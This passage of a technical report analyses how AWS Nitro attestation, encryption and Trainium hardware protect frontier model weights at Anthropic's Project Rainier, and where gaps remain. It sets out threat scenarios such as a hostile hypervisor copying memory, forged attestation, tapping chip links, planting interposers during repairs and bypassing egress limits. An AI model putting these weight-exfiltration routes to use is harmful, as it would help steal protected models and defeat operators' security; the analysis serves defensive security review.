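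Customers can use spare registers for their own measurements. In the re:Invent demonstration, the program computed a hash of the model's weights and added it to PCR15, which let a user check which model was answering. An outsider needs to know what software the other hashes represent to judge them. Nix, one of the two build tools in the demonstration, supports reproducible builds, in which anyone with the same source files gets the same image and therefore the same hashes. An auditor could use that to confirm what a developer's instances run without trusting the developer's description.

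### From CPU-only enclaves to Trainium2

AWS introduced this method in 2020 with Nitro Enclaves. An enclave is a small virtual machine that a customer creates from part of an existing instance's processor cores and memory. It has no network connection, permanent storage or login, and it communicates only with that instance, over a local channel. The hypervisor hashes the enclave's image and signs a document much like the one in the example.

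Enclaves cannot use GPUs or other accelerators, which makes them impractical for running a large model. They suit small, sensitive jobs such as signing payments or decrypting records. In a second transcript by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*, William Yap, the AWS product manager responsible for confidential computing, explained that AI customers wanted accelerators, fast networks and storage. An enclave with all of these would have been almost an ordinary instance, so AWS brought attestation to ordinary instances instead. NitroTPM had existed since 2022, and in 2025 AWS added the attestable images, the signed document and the link to KMS.

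Yap told the audience that Trainium2 supports NitroTPM, and in July 2026 AWS's *Requirements for using NitroTPM with Amazon EC2 instances* listed both Trn2 and Trn2u, the version for UltraServers. It did not list Trn1 or the newer Trn3, so the earlier claim by Yap's co-presenter that the new feature worked on all of AWS's instance types was too broad. The omission of Trn3 matters more, because a developer that moved its newest model from Trainium2 to Trainium3 would apparently have lost this check, at least as of July.

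NitroTPM also works only on virtualized instances, so a customer who rents bare metal to avoid Amazon's hypervisor gives up the hypervisor's signed statement.

So Anthropic could make the release of its keys on Rainier's Trainium2 machines depend on attestation, but the list cannot show whether it does. There is also a gap after step 7, because the instance has to pass the decrypted weights to the Trainium chips. In 2024, AWS described a plan to load weights into Trainium2 in encrypted form.

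### Why Nitro cannot vouch for itself

PCR0 and PCR1 would normally measure the initial boot code, which AWS controls and sometimes updates. AWS sets them to constant values because, if they held real hashes, an update could stop KMS from releasing the key to any customer whose policy included them. But with constant values, a customer cannot tell one version of this code from another.

AWS describes no register that identifies the version of the hypervisor or the Nitro Cards' firmware, so a customer on one of the newest Graviton5 servers could not use the attestation document to confirm that the host was running the Nitro Isolation Engine that AWS verified mathematically. The signature is the only evidence about the host. Graf said that only Nitro environments have the signing key, so a valid signature should show that the instance is on a Nitro host rather than an older server or someone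 else's computer. Customers have to trust AWS to keep that key off its debugging machines.

The signature on an attestation document cannot prove that Nitro works as Amazon says it does. Suppose Amazon installed a hypervisor that secretly copied customers' memory. The developer's image would start normally, NitroTPM would record the correct hashes, and the hypervisor would sign an accurate document. Every check would succeed, so KMS would release the key. The instance would then decrypt the weights, and the hypervisor would copy them.

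Amazon could also forge an attestation document with the expected hashes and its own public key. An outside key service would help a little against this, because the extra request would appear in the developer's log and someone might notice it, whereas the copying hypervisor would add no request to the log.

Yap compared the document to a passport, which is useful only if a recognized authority issues it. In the standard arrangement, Amazon both issues the document and checks it. AWS acknowledges its role as issuer, writing that the root of trust, the component everyone else has to trust, "resides within the AWS Nitro system". Trail of Bits likewise tells enclave developers that they must assume the hypervisor behaves correctly.

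Attestation is still useful against a remote operator. If AWS had overlooked some way for its staff to copy stored files, an operator who took the encrypted checkpoint could not decrypt it on another instance. But attestation offers almost no protection against Amazon as a company, and not much against a Nitro engineer who got hostile code into a signed release.

### The dispute over "confidential computing"

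In 2021, AWS defined confidential computing as using specialized hardware and its firmware to protect customers' code and data from outside access during processing. The definition does not mention attestation. AWS considers protection from the cloud operator the most important part and says that every Nitro instance has it. Protection from the customer's own staff is separate and optional, and AWS offers enclaves and now instance attestation for it.

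The Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry group of chipmakers, cloud providers and software companies, defines confidential computing more strictly than AWS does. Its paper *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022) requires computation in "a hardware-based, attested Trusted Execution Environment". The consortium added the word "attested" in November 2022, after AWS had published its own definition. The consortium does not require encryption, but it says that the environment may have to keep out the owner of the infrastructure. It also says that it is typically important that hardware a manufacturer can vouch for sign the evidence.

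Profian's *What is Confidential Computing?* (2022) applied an earlier version of that definition to AWS and concluded that Nitro Enclaves fail it because they do not protect customers well enough from the system's own administrators. Profian also argued that the attestation provider must have no connection to the cloud provider, because the cloud provider could otherwise report that attestation succeeded when it had not. Profian sold independent attestation, so it had an interest in this conclusion. Its argument is still correct within its limits, and the hypothetical hypervisor above is a version of the same problem.

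AWS's best argument is that the lack of an administrator login protects every customer on a Nitro host, even those who change no code, pay nothing extra and don't know about it. Attestation protects only customers who build a special image, track its hashes and write a correct policy. It is also just a signed report of a host's software, which restricts no one and would not remove an administrator's login if the host had one.

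Defenders of attested hardware can reply that it also removes operator access. AMD's SEV-SNP, for example, encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key and is meant to keep the hypervisor from reading it. The processor signs a report that the customer can trace back to AMD. To get around this protection, a dishonest cloud provider would need AMD's help, a stolen key or a flaw in the chip, whereas a dishonest Amazon could change Nitro without outside help. The report also gives the customer some evidence of the protection beyond the provider's own description.

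In practice, cloud providers have not delivered that independence. Eisoldt, Küchenmeister and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, examined the attested services of Microsoft, Google and AWS, looking for one where the customer had to trust only the chipmaker. They found none:

- **Microsoft** placed its own closed-source software between the customer's virtual machine and the AMD hardware. The customer could not check that software, and had to go through it to get the hardware's report.
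- **Google** let customers obtain reports directly from the AMD or Intel hardware. But the firmware that started the virtual machine was closed-source, so they could only compare its hash with a value that Google supplied.
- **AWS**, on its AMD instances, used open-source firmware, and customers could reproduce its hash themselves. But AMD's report covered only that firmware and not the operating system, and AWS altered the customer's image with a closed-source tool before launch.

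AWS customers could measure the operating system with NitroTPM, but Eisoldt and colleagues rejected that option because it requires trusting the hypervisor. AWS has since launched attestable images, which make the measurement much more complete, but the hypervisor still signs the result, so customers still have to trust it.

These findings help AWS's case because they show that a chipmaker's signature alone does not free a customer from having to trust the cloud provider. They do not show that Nitro is better. Eisoldt and colleagues left Nitro Enclaves out of the comparison because Amazon is both the hardware vendor and the cloud provider. Publishing the firmware and measuring more of the system could fix most of the weaknesses they found, but Nitro would also need an independent signer.

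Each side is right about a different adversary. The main protection against an ordinary AWS operator is that Nitro has no operator login, and attestation is a useful second barrier. A signature from a separate chipmaker would be worth having against Amazon itself, even though physical attacks have extracted the keys used to make such signatures.

### When Amazon makes the chip as well

On a server with an AMD processor, AMD can vouch for the processor independently of Amazon. Amazon designs the Nitro Cards, the Graviton processors and the Trainium chips, so for those parts the manufacturer and the cloud provider are the same company. Rainier's Trainium2 hosts have Intel processors, but Eisoldt and colleagues list only AMD's technology and Nitro as the bases for confidential computing at AWS. Even a report signed by Intel would describe the main processor, not the Trainium chips.

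The wording of the consortium's definition does not require the manufacturer to be a different company. Amazon could argue that a Nitro host has a hardware root of trust, produces attestations and has a manufacturer willing to vouch for it, and that every customer trusts some chipmaker. Wilson writes in his 2026 slides that confidential computing "fundamentally requires trust". An Intel customer has to believe that Intel did not build in a secret way to read memory, much as an AWS customer has to believe that Amazon did not.

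The best reply is that Intel does not usually have the customer's data in its buildings. To exploit a secret weakness, it would first need access to a server in someone else's data center, whereas Amazon already has the server. Neither company can easily cheat alone when one signs the attestation and the other runs the server. If one company does both, its signature adds little to its promise, and a customer worried about that company's executives or a secret court order has gained almost nothing.

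Amazon could narrow this gap while still using its own chips. Apple also designs the processors in its private AI cloud, and it publishes every production version of the software in a public log. Users' devices send requests only to servers that can show they are running a logged version. Customers still have to trust Apple's hardware, but Apple could not run special software on one server without either publishing it or breaking its own attestation. If AWS published its hypervisor and firmware versions in the same way and put their real hashes in the signed document, a developer could refuse to release its keys to any host running something else.

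## From the server to the chip: how far the claim covers Trainium

Once an instance has passed attestation and decrypted a model's weights, it sends them to the Trainium chips. While the model runs, most of the weights are in the chips' own memory, but nearly all the evidence about Nitro concerns the main processor and its memory. AWS says its promise of no operator access extends to the chips. That is probably true for remote operators, but AWS has published very little about how it protects the chips' memory and the links between them.

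### The April 2024 statement

In *A secure approach to generative AI with AWS*, AWS (2024) says that no Amazon employee has a mechanism to access a customer's Nitro instance or "data that customers send to a machine learning (ML) accelerator or GPU". AWS names Trainium among the accelerators covered. Taken literally, the wording excludes weights created on the chip during training, because nobody sent them there. AWS surely did not intend this exclusion, since it also lists model weights among the data that the infrastructure operator must be unable to access.

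AWS set out three principles for AI infrastructure:

- The company that runs the infrastructure must have no ability to access customers' AI data, including model weights.
- Customers must have a way to load weights into the hardware that keeps out their own users and software as well.
- The system must encrypt every externally accessible link between the devices in it.

In AWS's view, Nitro already isolated customer data from AWS staff. To isolate the data from the customer's own staff, AWS offered Nitro Enclaves, but these cannot use accelerators. It therefore announced a plan for an "end-to-end encrypted flow" on Trainium2 and Nvidia's Blackwell chips. An application would prove its identity to AWS's key service, KMS, then decrypt the weights and load them into the accelerator. AWS added that both chips "offer secure communications between devices". AWSInsider (2024), a trade publication,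 also reported the plan for Trainium2.

AWS's design does not rely on encrypted links to keep operators out. An operator without a login has no obvious way to intercept data on a cable, but a technician in the data center might be able to.

### A two-terabyte model

A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters (individual weights), each stored in two bytes, takes up 2,000 GB. According to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances and UltraServers*, a Trainium2 chip has 96 GB of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory inside the chip's package. Dividing 2,000 by 96 gives 20.8, so at least 21 chips are needed to hold the weights in HBM.

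A full-size Trn2 instance has only 16 chips, so this model cannot fit on one. An UltraServer joins four such instances and has 64 chips with about 6 TB of HBM in total. If the developer spreads the weights evenly, each chip holds about 31 GB and each server 500 GB. The rest of the memory is free for the calculations in progress. (In AWS's *Amazon EC2 高速コンピューティングインスタンスの仕様*, the Japanese version of its specifications, AWS lists 512 GiB per Trainium2 chip. This is almost certainly an error, since the hardware research firm SemiAnalysis also gives 96 GB.)

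Training needs much more memory. A common method uses about 16 bytes per parameter, because it stores a more precise copy of each weight and several running values used to update it. This model would need 16 TB, which requires at least 167 chips in three UltraServers. Protecting the weights of a model this size during training therefore depends on protecting several servers and the connections between them.

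The table follows the weights from storage to the chips and back.

| Stage | What AWS documents | What AWS leaves unsaid |
|---|---|---|
| Stored checkpoint | Encryption of local drives, and of network volumes if the customer chooses it | Whether a sudden power cut destroys the keys to local drives |
| Host memory | No operator login, and Intel's memory encryption | Any defense against tapping the encrypted memory |
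| PCIe link from host to chip | A direct connection between the instance and the chip | Whether anything encrypts the link |
| HBM in the chip | A general promise that no employee has a mechanism for access | Whether the chip encrypts its memory, and who can use its debugging functions |
| NeuronLink between chips | A 2024 statement that Trainium2 offers secure communications between devices | Whether that means encryption of NeuronLink |
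| EFA between servers | Encryption of all traffic | Why Trn3 is missing from a list of instances with this protection |
| Checkpoint written back | The same storage encryption as at the start | The same question about a power cut |

### From storage to host memory

A developer might keep the checkpoint on a network volume, on drives inside the servers, or on a shared file system. Each full-size Trn2 instance has four local drives of 1.92 TB. According to AWS's *Data protection in Amazon EC2*, a hardware module encrypts everything on these drives with a separate key for each customer and volume. The keys never leave the module, which AWS describes as "inaccessible to AWS personnel". Customers cannot turn this encryption off or supply their own keys, and the system destroys the keys when the instance stops.

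The weights may also arrive over the network from a shared file system. According to AWS's *Encrypting data in transit*, most versions of FSx for Lustre automatically encrypt this traffic for instances that support encryption in transit. AWS lists Trn2 among them.

The weights then pass through the host's main memory, where Nitro's protections are best documented. In the example, each server loads 500 GB. The connection to network volumes carries at most 80 gigabits per second, so loading takes at least 50 seconds. The program can then erase the copy in host memory, if its developers wrote it to do so. The copy in HBM must stay as long as the model runs, which might be weeks. If the host copy is erased, the weights depend on the host's protections for about a minute at each start and on the chips' protections for the rest of the run.

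### Inside the chip

The weights travel from the host to the chip over PCIe, the same kind of link that connects the Nitro Cards to the main board. The main processor decrypts data when reading it from memory, so the weights probably cross this link unencrypted. The PCIe standard includes optional encryption, but AWS does not mention it when describing Trn2. A technician would need special equipment to tap such a fast link, and nobody seems to have published an attempt on a Trainium server.

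AWS also does not mention encryption of HBM. In its data protection guide, it mentions memory encryption only for main processors. The security table in its specifications has columns for encrypted storage, encrypted network traffic and attestation, but none for accelerator memory. It seems unlikely that AWS encrypts HBM without advertising it, since it advertises memory encryption on its main processors.

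Encrypting HBM, like encrypting main memory, would do little to stop a remote operator. Protection depends more on whether AWS's staff can send the chip a command that reads its memory. Chips usually have debugging functions for the engineers who develop them, and a cloud provider needs some way to monitor temperatures and faults. To use these functions remotely, an operator would presumably have to go through the customer's instance, a Nitro Card or the server's management controller. AWS says that none of these gives its operators access to customers' data. If that is right, operators should not be able to read the chip's memory through them either.

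This is a reasonable argument, but outsiders can't check it because AWS has not disclosed which component loads Trainium's firmware, whether production chips have their debugging functions disabled, or whether a crashed chip saves a copy of its memory for engineers to examine. NCC Group tested how Google's private AI system handles crashes, but nobody seems to have published a similar test of Trainium.

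It is also unclear how AWS clears HBM between customers. AWS says it resets every block of a local drive when an instance stops, but it says nothing similar about accelerator memory. The smallest Trn2 instance has one chip and a sixteenth of the larger instance's processors and memory, which suggests that several customers can share one 16-chip server. AWS very likely clears the chips, since leaving one customer's data for the next would be a basic mistake. A developer that rents whole UltraServers would have to worry about this only when it returns them.

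### NeuronLink between chips

NeuronLink is Amazon's direct connection between Trainium chips. SemiAnalysis calls this kind of connection a scale-up network, as opposed to the scale-out network that connects groups of chips across a cluster. The scale-up network is much faster. On Nvidia's H100, for example, it carries 450 GB per second per chip, compared with 50 GB per second for the scale-out network.

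The data that a tap on NeuronLink would expose depends on the workload. When a trained model answers questions, each chip usually keeps its own share of the weights and sends intermediate results to the other chips. A tap would then collect data derived from users' questions but few or no weights. Some training methods gather each layer's weights from many chips just before computing that layer. A tap on the right links during such a run could collect large parts of the model.

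AWS's 2024 statement about secure communications suggests that Trainium2 protects NeuronLink traffic. But on its Trn2 product page, AWS says that all EFA traffic is encrypted in transit and describes only the speed and layout of NeuronLink. AWS may encrypt NeuronLink and see no reason to say so, may have dropped the idea, or may not regard a link inside a locked rack as externally accessible. The last explanation would be hard to justify for an UltraServer, because the links that join its four servers have to leave the boxes, and a technician could presumably reach them. Without clearer documentation, a developer should assume that NeuronLink is unencrypted.

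Trainium3 adds switches to the path between chips. According to AWS's description of Trn3, the larger UltraServer has 36 servers with four chips each. A switch called NeuronSwitch connects the chips within a server, and two more switches connect the servers. A network switch usually has its own firmware and a way for administrators to manage it. If the traffic is readable, someone who controls a switch might be able to copy it without touching a cable.

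This would be a route for a remote operator as well as a technician. AWS may manage the switches through Nitro and block logins to them too, but it does not say so in its description of the hardware. AWS mentions only instances and accelerators in its promise, and a switch between servers is not clearly part of either.

### EFA between servers

Traffic that leaves an UltraServer uses the Elastic Fabric Adapter (EFA), AWS's network interface for large clusters. EFA supports remote direct memory access, in which network hardware moves data from one server's memory to another's without the main processors handling each piece. AWS says Nitro hardware encrypts all of this traffic without slowing it down. The encryption uses 256-bit keys and lets the receiver detect whether anyone has altered the data.

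The EFA connection between instances is the best-documented link in the cluster. That documentation matters because each full-size Trn2 instance can send 3.2 terabits per second over it, enough to transfer the entire 2 TB model in five seconds. The size of the weights may slow down a thief who has to send them out of the building, but it is hardly an obstacle inside the cluster. With encryption, someone who taps a cable or controls an ordinary network switch gets only unreadable data, but encryption would not help against hostile firmware on the Nitro Card that does the encrypting.

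AWS's automatic encryption between instances applies only within one AWS region, and only if the traffic does not pass through a device such as a load balancer. AWS encrypts traffic between regions at the physical layer before it leaves AWS's secured buildings. A developer who copies checkpoints between regions can avoid depending on that encryption by encrypting the files first.

Customers can also require encrypted traffic on their private networks. In November 2025, AWS described a setting that drops unencrypted traffic and allows new resources only on compatible Nitro instances. This makes a mistake in the customer's own configuration less likely to expose the weights.

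AWS's list of instances with encryption in transit includes Trn1, Trn2 and Trn2u, the version of Trn2 for UltraServers. As of July 2026 it did not include Trn3, although AWS had added other instances launched that year. The most likely explanation is incomplete documentation, because Trn3 uses EFA, which AWS says always encrypts traffic, and AWS also left Trn3 out of its general specification tables. A customer moving a valuable model to Trn3 should still ask AWS whether Trn3 instances encrypt traffic in transit.

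When a training run saves a checkpoint, the weights travel from the chips through host memory to the Nitro card, which encrypts them for storage. A long run can leave many checkpoints, each containing a complete model that persists without power. An attacker would therefore probably target the checkpoints and their keys before trying to read the weights from 64 chips.

### What someone could carry away

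Suppose a technician removes part of the UltraServer that runs the 2 TB model.

One Trainium2 chip held about 31 GB, or a sixty-fourth of the weights. But HBM loses its contents without power, probably within seconds or minutes, so the thief would have to cool the chip or keep it powered, then find a way to read memory sealed inside the package. Even a perfect reading would yield only a fragment that could not run by itself. During training the weights also change at every step, so fragments taken at different times would not quite match. A finished model is more exposed because a company may run identical copies on many UltraServers, and a thief could collect fragments from several of them. But removing each chip would break a server, and somebody would notice.

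One server held 500 GB of weights in its 16 chips, and these would disappear in the same way. Its host memory would also lose its contents, along with the key that encrypted them. The drives are a larger concern because they hold nearly 7.7 TB in total, and a developer who wanted fast restarts might have kept the whole model there. The thief would then have both an encrypted copy and the hardware module that held the keys. AWS says the keys are destroyed when an instance stops, but does not say what happens if someone pulls the power cable. If the module keeps them only in memory that needs power, as Nitro Cards do with the keys for network volumes, the thief could not decrypt the copy.

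One 1.92 TB drive is slightly too small to hold the whole model. Its contents are encrypted and the key stays in the server, so a stolen drive should be useless to the thief. AWS's documentation is clearest about this case.

Newer chips change these numbers because they have more memory and connect in larger groups. According to AWS, a Trainium3 chip has 144 GB of HBM, so 14 chips could hold the model. If the developer spread it over all 144 chips of the larger UltraServer, each chip would hold about 14 GB and each server 56 GB. According to 智东西's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese report from AWS's December conference, Trainium4 will have twice the memory of Trainium3 and will connect up to 1,152 chips in one group. Seven chips could hold the model, or it could be spread over the full group with less than 2 GB on each chip.

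The developer chooses between these extremes, mostly based on speed and cost. Spreading the weights across more chips leaves less on any stolen chip but gives an attacker more links to tap. In all these cases, stealing parts is a poor way to get the weights, and a technician would do better to intercept data while the machine is running.

### What AWS has delivered since 2024

Trn2 became generally available on December 3, 2024, according to AWS's *Amazon EC2 Trn2 instances are generally available* (2024). Instance attestation followed in September 2025. The full-size Trn2 instances support it, but as of September 2026 the single-chip version did not, based on AWS's specifications, which listed no NitroTPM for it.

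Whether this fulfills the 2024 plan depends on how one reads it. AWS had said that customers would be able to "decrypt and load sensitive AI data into an ML accelerator" after a check of their application. A developer can now do that through an attested instance that shuts out the developer's own staff. According to Kazuya's automatic transcript, an AWS speaker at the company's 2025 conference said that customers have to decrypt data inside the instance to process it.

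But "end-to-end" encryption normally means that data stays encrypted until it reaches its destination, which here would be the chip. AWS does not seem to have announced this for any Trainium chip. The timeline in Wilson's 2026 slides includes instance attestation and the Isolation Engine, but no encrypted path into an accelerator. AWS has apparently delivered the part of the plan that keeps out the customer's staff, but has not shown that it delivered the encrypted links.

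Less is documented about the protection of later chips. AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025) focuses on speed, memory and energy use. Trn3 also appears to lack attestation, so AWS's documented protections are weaker for its newer chip than for Trainium2.

In December 2026, AWS introduced Trainium3SR, which pairs Trainium3 with a second chip that has very fast built-in memory. Dotson explains that Trainium3 processes the user's prompt and the second chip generates the answer. Generating each word requires the model's weights, so the second chip presumably holds some of them too, which would add another memory and another link to the weights' path. The system is only in limited preview, and there seems to be no public description of how AWS protects that memory or link.

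At the same conference, AWS CEO Matt Garman presented a new generation of Nitro Cards with four times the bandwidth of the last. In the remarks that Haranas reports, he mentioned security only in general terms. Trainium4 will depend even more heavily on NeuronLink because one group will contain more than a thousand chips.

### Which earlier evidence applies to the chip

In the 2024 post, AWS follows its promise about accelerators by saying that NCC Group has validated Nitro's design. But NCC Group finished its report about 20 months before Trn2 became available, and the review covered neither accelerators nor the Nitro Cards. It supports the argument that operators have no login on the host, which protects the chip only indirectly.

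AWS's older proofs, about start-up code and message handling, also help by protecting the host. The Isolation Engine's proof covers neither Trn2 hosts nor the memory of any accelerator.

In an experiment on AWS, the Amsterdam team showed that the Nitro hypervisor's main memory map left out customers' memory, but the server they attacked had no AI accelerator. Accelerators commonly make some of their memory available to the host as a range of PCIe addresses, and no outsider seems to have checked whether AWS keeps those addresses out of the hypervisor's map too. The experiment does not show that it does, though it would be natural for AWS to treat them the same way.

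The physical attacks of 2025 are less applicable to Trainium, because its HBM has no socket for an interposer. In that respect the weights are safer in the chip than in the host's memory. A technician would have to tap PCIe or NeuronLink instead, and the 2025 experiments do not show how hard that would be.

Attestation covers the instance but not its Trainium chips, since none of the registers AWS describes identifies the chips' firmware. Nvidia's recent AI chips can produce signed reports about themselves, although TEE.fail describes a way around the check. Amazon does not seem to offer an equivalent for Trainium, so a developer cannot make the release of its keys depend on the state of the chips that will hold the weights.

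## The public record: who runs what at Project Rainier

Amazon and Anthropic have published a good deal about Project Rainier's size and funding, but much less about how they protect the weights there. Neither company seems to have said publicly that Rainier uses Nitro's protections, although it very probably does. Claude's weights are also in places where those protections work differently or do not exist.

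### Half a million chips, then a million

AWS announced Rainier at its re:Invent conference in December 2024, according to Data Centre Magazine's *AWS*. By late October 2025, Anthropic was using the cluster, which had nearly half a million Trainium2 chips. Amazon said the cluster had more than five times the computing power Anthropic had used to train its previous models.

Amazon also writes that Rainier connects "tens of thousands" of UltraServers, but at 64 chips each, half a million chips would fill only about 7,800. The same chips would fill about 31,000 single servers of 16 chips, so Amazon may have confused servers with UltraServers.

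In April 2026, Anthropic said it was using more than a million Trainium2 chips to train and serve Claude. In an announcement that month, Amazon still described Rainier as having nearly half a million chips, though news reports often treat the larger figure as Rainier's size. The remaining chips could be in newer Rainier buildings or elsewhere in AWS. Neither company seems to have published a later count for Rainier alone.

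Amazon names one of Project Rainier's sites, in St. Joseph County, Indiana. *AWS’ mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic’s Claude* (Albergotti, 2025) cites an unnamed source who placed Rainier in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. SiliconANGLE (2025) described a single campus with all the chips in seven buildings. Another 23 buildings were reportedly to follow, and the planned capacity was over 2.2 gigawatts. Amazon calls Indiana one of several sites, so SiliconANGLE probably attributed the whole cluster to its largest campus.

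Because Rainier has several sites, the weights may have to travel between them. Amazon says that EFA, its cluster network, connects UltraServers both within and across data centers. The Nitro hardware automatically encrypts traffic between instances only within one AWS region, and Amazon has not said how Rainier's sites are divided among regions. AWS still encrypts traffic between regions on the lines between its buildings. It also encrypts all inter-region traffic that uses VPC peering, a direct link between private networks.

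Albergotti also reported that most of Rainier's chips were doing inference. Each group of chips that answers questions needs a complete copy of the model, and a thief would need to steal only one copy. If half the cluster served a two-terabyte model, with one copy on each UltraServer, there would be about 3,900 copies.

### The contracts up to late 2026

In the April 2026 agreement, Anthropic committed to spend more than $100 billion on AWS technology over ten years in return for up to five gigawatts of new capacity. The agreement covers Trainium2, Trainium3 and Trainium4, and includes an option on later chips. Anthropic expected nearly one gigawatt of Trainium2 and Trainium3 to come online by the end of 2026. Customers were already using Trainium3 in early 2026, and Amazon expected to begin delivering Trainium4 in 2027. Claude's weights are therefore moving onto newer chips, and AWS has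 so far documented fewer protections for Trainium3 than for Trainium2.

The deal also includes tens of millions of cores of Graviton, Amazon's general-purpose processor. Servers with the newest version, Graviton5, run the mathematically verified Nitro Isolation Engine. Anthropic could use these servers for supporting work, such as managing training jobs or storing credentials, which would then be more strongly isolated than on its Trainium2 hosts. Neither company has said how many of the cores are Graviton5.

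Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110.0 billion whether or not it uses the capacity, although it pays only as Amazon delivers. Amazon had invested $8 billion in Anthropic before April 2026, added $5 billion that month, and may invest another $20 billion if Anthropic meets certain commercial milestones. Amazon therefore owns the servers, supplies the chips, and owns part of Anthropic.

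### Who does which job

Amazon describes Rainier as an "EC2 UltraCluster", which suggests that the usual EC2 division of work applies. Neither company has published a detailed division for Rainier, so the table relies partly on how EC2 normally works.

| Work | Who does it | What that party gains |
|---|---|---|
| Designing the chips and Nitro Cards | Amazon, with Anthropic's advice on the chips | The ability to build in a means of access |
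| Guarding and powering the buildings | AWS | Control over who enters |
| Installing and repairing servers | AWS technicians, possibly with contractors | Physical contact with hosts |
| Updating the hypervisor and the cards' firmware | AWS | Control of the software beneath the instance |
| Running the programs that train and serve Claude | Anthropic | Full use of the weights |
| Deciding which staff and programs may open the weights | Anthropic | Control of logins and key policies |

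Anthropic is the only user of Rainier that Amazon names in its October 2025 account. This somewhat supports the assumption that no other customer's instances share hosts with Anthropic's. If so, attackers would lose the easiest starting point for attacks like L1TF Reloaded.

The division is less clear among the engineers. Amazon says engineers at Anthropic and at Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip subsidiary, communicate almost daily about everything from small optimizations to the design of future chips. TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) describes a programming tool that lets users control the order in which a Trainium chip runs operations and how it manages memory. Anthropic needs that level of control to get the last few percent of performance out of the hardware.

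This contact probably both helps and harms security. Anthropic's engineers may know far more about Trainium's debugging functions and memory than AWS has published, and they can ask for changes. But Annapurna's engineers probably learn a lot about how Claude runs. A thief with the weights would still need the model's architecture, and someone who had spent months tuning its code would already know much of it.

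Since December 2025, Annapurna has belonged to a separate organization that reports to Amazon CEO Andy Jassy, not to the head of AWS (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*). AWS promises in its service terms that "AWS personnel" have no technical means of reading a customer's content. A lawyer could ask whether that phrase includes Annapurna's staff, who design the Nitro Cards. AWS's 2024 statement about AI accelerators is better for customers on this point because it covers all Amazon employees.

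### Repairs and the people who make them

A cluster with tens of thousands of servers always has some that need attention. Neither company has published a failure rate for Rainier. If 1% of 31,000 servers needed a technician in a year, that would mean about 310 visits, or nearly one a day. At 5%, it would be more than four a day. With a million chips, these figures would double.

New equipment adds to this. Jassy said in October 2026 that AWS was installing an AI accelerator about every 14 seconds (Millward, 2026, *Amazon Q3 Earnings*). Earlier in the year, Amazon reported delivering more than 2.1 million AI chips in twelve months, or about one every 15 seconds. These figures are for all of AWS and don't cover repairs, but they suggest that AWS needs a large workforce to handle AI hardware and has had to expand it quickly.

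Most repairs should not expose the weights. AWS would normally stop the customer's instance before anyone opened the server. The memory then loses its contents and the system destroys the keys to the local drives, so the technician works on a machine that no longer holds a usable copy of the weights.

A technician could install an interposer for tapping memory during a legitimate repair and leave it behind. Neighboring machines keep running during the repair, so the technician may also be within reach of the cables of another server that is serving Claude.

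AWS says it admits only employees and contractors with a legitimate business need, and that employees who no longer have that need immediately lose access, even if they still work for Amazon. Staff escort visitors at all times. AWS also says it logs and routinely audits all physical access "by AWS employees", which leaves out contractors. AWS almost certainly logs them too, since they must pass through the same doors, but a customer with a negotiated contract might want that in writing.

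More basically, an entry log records who entered the building, not what they did at a rack. Cameras may capture some of that. AWS does not say whether it requires two people to be present when someone opens a server, or whether anyone inspects the server before it returns to use. Either measure would make an interposer much harder to hide.

AWS has stricter rules for disposal. It classifies every storage device that has held customer data as critical and sets standards for installing, servicing and destroying it. The published rules do not mention failed Trainium chips or memory modules, which is reasonable because both lose their contents without power.

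### Anthropic's own controls

Anthropic described some of its protections in May 2025, when it introduced a stricter set of safeguards called AI Safety Level 3 alongside its model Claude Opus 4. It said the safeguards included more than 100 security controls, aimed mainly at sophisticated attackers other than governments, but it named only a few of the controls.

The most distinctive control limits outgoing bandwidth, the rate at which data can leave the systems that hold the weights. Because the weights are so large, a low limit makes theft slow. Copying out a two-terabyte model would take a little over two days at 10 megabytes per second and 23 days at one megabyte per second. Unusual traffic can also trigger an alarm before most of the model has left. Anthropic called these controls preliminary and said it expected to tighten them over time.

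This limit should work well against an intruder who has taken over an instance or stolen an employee's login. It would do much less against a hostile host, because every byte that leaves an instance passes through a Nitro Card and then a network that AWS runs. If Anthropic enforces the limit with software inside its instances, a hostile host could copy the weights from memory and send them out without going through that software. If Anthropic uses AWS's network settings instead, AWS's equipment enforces the limit. AWS's own monitoring might detect the traffic, which would help against a rogue AWS employee but not against AWS itself.

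Anthropic also requires two people to authorize access to the weights. A hostile host could get around this rule by reading the weights after an approved program had loaded the model. The rule still offers some protection if it also governs the release of decryption keys. A stored copy would then stay encrypted until two people approved its use, and a hostile host could get the weights only if Anthropic ran the model on it.

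The other named controls would not protect against the host. Anthropic allows only approved programs to run on its staff's computers, which makes it harder to plant malicious software there, but a hostile hypervisor does not run on those computers. Anthropic also tightened the process for changing its own systems, but that process does not cover changes that AWS makes to the software underneath them.

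The controls deal with Anthropic's employees and with outsiders who break into its accounts, so none of this is a fault in them. Anthropic has to rely on Nitro to protect the host, much as AWS relies on Anthropic to keep its passwords safe.

### What the companies have said about Nitro at Rainier

Amazon does not mention Nitro or attestation in its October 2025 account of Rainier. Neither company mentions them in the April 2026 announcements, where Amazon refers only in passing to the "security of AWS". Neither seems to have said publicly that Rainier uses Nitro's operator restrictions, that Anthropic requires attestation before releasing its keys, or that Anthropic has special security terms.

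It is safe to infer that Rainier runs on Nitro. Amazon calls Rainier an EC2 cluster of Trainium2 UltraServers, and AWS says that all EC2 instances launched since the start of 2018 use Nitro. AWS also lists a Nitro version for the Trainium2 UltraServer instances that customers can rent. Rainier could differ, since Amazon's chief Trainium architect called it "one-of-its-kind", but building half a million chips' worth of servers without Nitro would mean replacing the system that connects every EC2 server to its storage and network, and it is hard to see why AWS would do that.

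Attestation is optional, so the same reasoning does not apply to it. AWS supports it on Trainium2, and Anthropic has the skill and a strong reason to use it. But a customer has to build special machine images and maintain the key policies, which could be a burden on a cluster where engineers change the software constantly. Outsiders have no good basis for guessing whether Anthropic uses it.

Special terms seem likely for a customer that has committed more than $100 billion. They might include inspections, approval of certain software updates, or a higher limit on what Amazon would owe after a theft. Companies have good reasons to keep such terms private, so their silence is weak evidence that none exist. But nobody outside the two companies can count on undisclosed terms.

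### Claude on Bedrock

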